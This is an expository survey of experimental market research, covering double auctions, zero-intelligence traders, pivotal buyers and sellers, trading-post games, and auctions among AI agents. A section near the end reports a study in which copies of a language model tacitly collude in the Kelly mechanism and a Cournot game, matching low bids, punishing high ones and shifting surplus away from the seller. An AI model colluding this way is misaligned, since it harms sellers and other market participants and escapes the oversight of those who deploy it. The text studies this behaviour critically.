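*Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* (Kimbrough and Smyth, 2018) describes a particularly hard test that Smith and Arlie Williams published in 1990. Four buyers and four sellers traded identical units that had the same value to every buyer and the same cost to every seller. In some periods the buyers wanted 16 units and the sellers had only 11. Buyers who miss out have a reason to outbid the others until the price equals what a unit is worth to them, so at the competitive price the sellers get the entire gain of $1.10 per unit and the buyers earn only a 10-cent commission. Any lower price that covered the sellers' costs would have been just as efficient, but in all six sessions prices reached the extreme that favoured the scarce side within five periods. The traders completed all 11 trades in 28 of 30 periods. When the experimenters made the other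 side scarce, prices moved to the opposite extreme.

### Traders who bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 that a market can be highly efficient without traders who think. They replaced people with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and asks but never traded at a loss. The programs still captured most of the possible gains from trade.

The earlier double-auction example shows why. Suppose the three buyers' bids of 90, 70 and 40 euros are their true values and the three sellers' asks of 20, 50 and 80 euros are their costs. The best outcome is two trades with a total gain of 90 euros. A program picks a buyer and a seller at random, draws a random bid between zero and the buyer's value and a random ask between the seller's cost and 100 euros, and makes the trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The chance of a trade is 34% if the 90-euro buyer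 meets the 20-euro seller, but only 6% if the 40-euro buyer meets that seller and 3% if the 90-euro buyer meets the 80-euro seller. The traders with the most to gain therefore tend to trade early, and once they have left, most of the wasteful trades are impossible. If the program repeats this until nobody can trade, the average gain is 93% of the maximum.

Economists call this order of trading the Marshallian path. People tended to follow it too in the double auctions that Martinelli and colleagues ran without a dominant seller, making the trades with the largest gains first, especially in the early rounds.

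Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, concludes from such simulations that some market outcomes are robust to how intelligent the traders are, while others are sensitive to it. Gode and Sunder's result shows that the auction's rules sort buyers and sellers well, but because a random program never tries to move the price, the result cannot show how much a large trader would gain by holding back.

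High efficiency may also hide a large transfer between buyers and sellers. *The Competitive Market Paradox* reports on 58 double-auction sessions in which traders captured 99.5% of the possible gains on average, although average prices differed moderately from the competitive level. It illustrates the transfer with a market whose average price is off the competitive level. Traders capture 99% of the gains there, but buyers earn 13/9 of what sellers earn, whereas the two sides would earn the same at the competitive price.

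### When one trader can move the price

In Smith and Williams's design, no single trader could profitably influence the price. Charles Holt, Loren Langan and Anne Villamil changed this in 1986. Their markets had five buyers and five sellers. Two traders on one side were large enough to gain by holding units back, and nobody on the other side could profitably respond. Martinelli and colleagues report that prices ended up above the competitive level in half of these markets. The effect on total value was bound to be small, since holding back two units would waste only 4% of the possible gains.

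Kimbrough and Smyth separated the effect of market power from the effect of having few traders. All their markets had four buyers and four sellers, who traded by voice for five periods. A unit was worth 17.70 Canadian dollars to any buyer and cost any seller 15.40, and both parties to a trade earned a 25-cent commission. The buyers wanted four units each, or 16 in total. The sellers had 11 units between them in one version and 15 in another.

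With 11 units for sale, a buyer gains nothing by holding back, because the other three still want 12. With 15 for sale, every buyer is pivotal in the sense used for electricity suppliers. A buyer who pays the competitive price of 17.70 dollars for each of four units earns only 1 dollar in commissions. If she asks for just two, total demand drops to 14, the sellers compete for buyers, and the price can fall to 15.40. She then earns 5.10 dollars on the two units. The sellers can respond by holding back units too. Kimbrough and Smyth also ran the reverse case, with more units for sale than buyers wanted.

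| Units wanted / for sale | Competitive price | Average price in the last period | Share of possible gains, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 11 | $17.70 | $17.76 | 98.6% |
| 16 / 15 | $17.70 | $16.80 | 91.3% |
| 16 / 15, values and costs private | $17.70 | $15.90 | 89.7% |
| 11 / 16 | $15.40 | $15.44 | 89.1% |
| 15 / 16 | $15.40 | $15.61 | 90.7% |

Prices converged to the competitive level when no trader was pivotal, and stayed away from it when any trader was. The effect on efficiency is less clear. With excess demand, efficiency was about 7 percentage points lower when there were pivotal buyers. With excess supply, there was no such drop when there were pivotal sellers, but only because one session without them had a period with no trade. Excluding that period raises efficiency without pivotal sellers from 89.1% to 94%.

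Traders in these markets knew everyone's values and costs, except in the version where these were private. Smith had found in a few early sessions that this knowledge could stop prices from converging, perhaps because sellers held out when they saw how unequal the competitive outcome would be. Kimbrough and Smyth's results suggest that market power was the cause instead, since prices were even further from the competitive level when values were private. In two of the private sessions the price fell to the sellers' costs, although buyers wanted more units than the sellers had.

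It is uncertain how the buyers achieved this. Holt had argued that within a single period it always pays to make a profitable trade at the last moment, so holding back makes sense only as a way to influence later periods. Kimbrough and Smyth found little evidence that particular buyers or sellers systematically held back. They also ran four sessions in which the scarce side changed halfway through. In the two without pivotal traders, prices soon moved to the new competitive level, but in the two with pivotal traders they hardly moved. Prices in the sessions with pivotal traders seem to have depended more on the bargain traders had already struck than on supply and demand, though two sessions are very little evidence.

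### Two buyers and two sellers

Martinelli and colleagues study the smallest market in which theory still predicts a competitive outcome. In their game, traders submit a price and a quantity to a clearing house, which matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. They prove that every Nash equilibrium with trade is competitive if, roughly, at least two buyers and two sellers want to trade at any competitive price. If one of two such sellers asks for more than the other, she loses the sale.

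In their experiment two units cost 2 and 15 dollars to supply, and any others cost 30. The two buyers valued a first unit at 32 and 19 dollars, and a second at no more than 4. Both cheap units should therefore be sold, at a price between 15 and 19 dollars. Each seller had one of the cheap units in one version, while a single seller had both in the other. That seller could earn at most 21 dollars by selling both units at 19, but up to 28 by selling only one, for 30, to the buyer who valued it at 32. This would lose 4 of the possible 34 dollars in gains from trade, or 12%.

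The researchers tested both versions under two trading rules, with 240 people playing 20 rounds each. One rule was the continuous double auction. Under the other, traders sent sealed offers to the clearing house, which paid sellers their asks, charged buyers their bids and kept the difference. The results are for the last ten rounds.

| | Average price | Share of possible gains | Units traded, as a share of two |
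|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction, cheap units split | $16.89 | 88.6% | 80% |
| Double auction, one seller has both | $18.18 | 75.1% | 57% |
| Sealed offers, cheap units split | $15.73 | 69.5% | 59% |
| Sealed offers, one seller has both | $15.78 | 72.0% | 52% |

Prices were competitive in the double auction with rival sellers, but groups of four did not reach the near-perfect efficiency of larger groups. A single seller raised the price, and her markets lost 25% of the gains from trade, twice what they would have lost if she had always sold one unit to the buyer who valued it more. Some of the loss therefore came from rounds in which the traders failed to agree or the unit went to the buyer who valued it less.

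She also faced a problem that does not arise when everyone trades at once. After selling one unit at a high price, she had a reason to offer the other for less, and buyers who expected this could wait. Martinelli and colleagues found some signs of this effect, but it was too weak to bring the price down to the competitive level.

Having a single seller did not change the price under sealed offers, probably because she could not find out what buyers would pay. Traders learned only the prices and quantities of past trades, and a trader whose offer failed made no trade that round. Efficiency rose over the 20 rounds and was close to that of the double auction by the end. Daniel Friedman and Joseph Ostroy had found the same difference between the two kinds of rules in 1995, with more traders and divisible goods. They suggested that traders who know only their own values can learn, through trading,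 to behave as if they knew everybody's.

### Trading posts

Smith called the double auction's success with so few traders a scientific mystery. Duffy, Matros and Temzelides (2011), in *Competitive behavior in market games*, ask whether this success depends on the auction's rules. They test a market game of the kind that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised, in which people bring what they want to sell to a trading post and receive a share of what others bring.

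Their game has two goods, x and y, and no money. Half of the players start each round with 10 units of x and 200 of y, and the other half with the reverse. A player who ends up with x and y earns x²y points in the first group and xy² in the second, so players put more weight on the good they start with less of. Everybody bids some amount of one good. The post then divides the x that was bid among the people who bid y, and the y among those who bid x, using the proportional-share rule.

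If W is a player's large endowment and w the small one, and there are n players of each kind, each player's bid in the Nash equilibrium with trade is

b = ((2W − w) × n − 2W) / (3n − 2)

which gives 95 units for n = 2 and 125 for n = 10. Price-takers would bid 130. There is always another Nash equilibrium in which nobody bids anything, because a lone bid gets nothing in return.

Duffy and colleagues ran three sessions with groups of 4 and three with groups of 20, each lasting 25 rounds. Players saw the total bids after every round, and one randomly drawn round determined their pay. Players never settled into the no-trade equilibrium, and everybody traded in the last five rounds.

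| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium bid | 95 | 125 |
| Average bids of the two kinds of player | 94 and 99 | 123 and 121 |
| Nash equilibrium payoff, as a share of the competitive payoff | 84.4% | 99.6% |
| Actual average payoff, as a share of the competitive payoff | 84% | 95% |

Duffy and colleagues report efficiency relative to the Nash equilibrium, so their figures of about 100% for groups of 4 mean that players did as well as the theory of strategic bidding predicts, which is well below the competitive outcome. The bottom two rows measure efficiency relative to the competitive payoff instead. Payoffs grow with the cube of a player's bundle, so a small shortfall in goods causes a larger one in payoffs. A player with about 5.5% less of each good than in the competitive equilibrium would get 84% of the competitive payoff.

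Play therefore did approach competitive equilibrium as the number of players rose, because the Nash equilibrium moved there. With 20 players the two predictions, 125 and 130, are so close that three sessions are too few to distinguish them. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers reshuffled the groups of 4 every round but kept the groups of 20 together. Reshuffling groups of 20 required 40 people, and the laboratory was too small to hold them.

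Larger groups still made mistakes. In one session with 20 players, those who started with y earned about 17% less than in the Nash equilibrium, while the others earned 11% more. The players who started with y could have improved their terms by all bidding less, but they never coordinated to do so.

In another treatment, 20 players started with the bundles they would have had in the Nash equilibrium, so the only equilibrium was not to trade. About two thirds traded anyway in the last five rounds. They typically bid about 10 units, twice the 5 that would have taken them to the competitive allocation. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people want to do something when asked to trade, and that mistakes this small reduce payoffs only slightly. They also offer an evolutionary explanation: if one player of each kind experiments with trading, both do better than those who do not trade, so a market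 without trade does not last.

Two traders on each side were enough in one experiment and too few in the other because the trading rules differed. At a trading post, players commit quantities, and a player who bids less gets better terms on the rest because nobody can step in with a better offer. In a double auction, a rival can undercut anyone who holds out for a better price. The same difference exists between firms that choose quantities and firms that choose prices.

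The double auction does not always do better, however. Huber, Shubik and Sunder (2010), in *Three minimal market institutions with human and algorithmic agents*, compared it with two kinds of trading post in closed economies, where cash that one person spends becomes another's income. Outcomes tended to move towards the competitive prediction as the number of players rose, but those in the double auctions deviated from it significantly and persistently. None of the three sets of rules did best on all six measures. Simulations with algorithmic traders confirmed that the rules matter.

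Double-auction prices may not settle when several markets are connected. *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium* describes a 2004 experiment in which Christopher Anderson and colleagues had people trade in double auctions in Herbert Scarf's economy, where tâtonnement never converges. The results strongly supported the tâtonnement model, which predicts that prices circle the equilibrium. When traders submitted whole schedules instead, prices were steadier and efficiency was higher.

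### Language models in the Kelly mechanism

Some recent experiments use software in place of people. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro language model compete in the Kelly mechanism and in a Cournot game. Each copy ran in a separate session and could not read the others' instructions or reasoning.

The models' behaviour depended on their instructions. When told to maximise profit in the current round only, they gave best responses, and repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise total profit over many rounds, with no further advice, they changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

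A third set of instructions explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and the costs would fall. It also suggested tactics, such as bidding low as a signal, matching a low bid and punishing a high one. The models then lowered their bids together. In the run that Yao and colleagues describe, two models started at the Nash bid of 0.5. One cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The first then stayed at 0.1 and waited for the other to match it.

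This is weak evidence that language models collude of their own accord, because the instructions practically spelled out the scheme. It does show that they can collude without communicating. With more than two players, they did so only if they could see each other's individual bids. If they saw only the total, their bids became erratic. The total is all that a bidder needs to work out its payoff, but it doesn't show who has broken the agreement.

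Yao and colleagues judge outcomes by the sum of the bidders' payoffs, which leaves out the seller's revenue and so changes what their results mean. In the following table, two bidders in the Kelly mechanism each value the whole resource at 2, and two buyers in the Cournot game each value a unit at 15 and pay a price equal to the total quantity. The seller's figures for the Cournot game assume that the price also equals the cost of supplying one more unit, as in Johari and Tsitsiklis's model.

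| | Kelly: Nash (bids of 0.5) | Kelly: cooperation (bids of 0.1) | Cournot: Nash (5 units each) | Cournot: cooperation (3.75 units each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' combined payoff | 1.0 | 1.8 | 50 | 56.3 |
| Seller's revenue or profit | 1.0 | 0.2 | 50 | 28.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100 | 84.4 |
| Share of the attainable total | 100% | 100% | 89% | 75% |

In the Kelly mechanism, cooperation only transfers surplus from the seller to the bidders, although Yao and colleagues describe it as a move to the social optimum. The Nash equilibrium is already efficient because the two bidders are identical. In the Cournot game, cooperation makes the buyers better off but the market less efficient, because they buy even less than in the Nash equilibrium.

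The cooperation was also fragile. When the researchers forced one Cournot buyer to raise its quantity in the sixth round, the other immediately raised its own, then returned to cooperating after a forced concession. In another run, a model began to defect in the ninth of ten rounds and played its best response in the last. When the buyers valued the good very differently, they stopped matching each other and played best responses.

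### First-price auctions among AI agents

Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, consider a market in which AI models bid for the right to answer a user's question. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the question and earns a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. As in other pay-as-bid auctions, a model that bids far below what winning is worth to it may lose to one that would give a worse answer. In the worst case, such auctions lose 1/e, or about 37%, of the attainable value. If the bidders' values are independent, the worst-case loss is 1/e², or about 14%.

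Trivedi and colleagues prove that the loss is smaller when the winner always has a serious rival. Suppose at least two bidders always value the job at half or more of the average top value. Competition between them keeps the winning bid, and so the winner's value, at or above that level. The general 63% guarantee then applies only to the value above that level, so the auction delivers at least 82% of the maximum.

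They also simulated auctions using test results from 110 language models on more than 30,000 questions. A model's value for a question was its estimated chance of a correct answer minus a cost that rose with its size. A program computed approximate equilibrium bids for the models, so the simulation measures the loss from strategic bidding but leaves out collusion of the kind in the Kelly experiment.

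With all 110 models bidding, the auction achieved 99.2% of the attainable value, or 98.8% when the program searched for an equilibrium that was bad for efficiency. Sending every question to the single best model would have achieved 78%. Small markets did worse than the full auction. Trivedi and colleagues drew many random groups of 2 to 25 models and sorted them by the strength of their theorem's guarantee for each group. Among the groups with the weakest guarantee, the worst one in a thousand kept 82–85% of the attainable value, depending on the equilibrium.

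To see what causes the loss, they also put together groups of four models whose best answers were worth about the same in total. The losses below are for the less favourable equilibrium.

| Four bidders | How far the second-best trails the best, on average | How far the winner bids below its value | Loss guaranteed not to exceed | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar general models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 0.4% |
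| General models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| Two general models, two weaker ones | 15.9% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| One general model, three weaker ones | 35.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% | 5.1% |

Every row has the same number of bidders. The loss is largest where one model has no close rival, and replacing one weak model with a second strong one removes most of it. As in auctions of identical units, bidding below value causes a loss only when bidders do so by different amounts, so that a weaker model outbids the best one.
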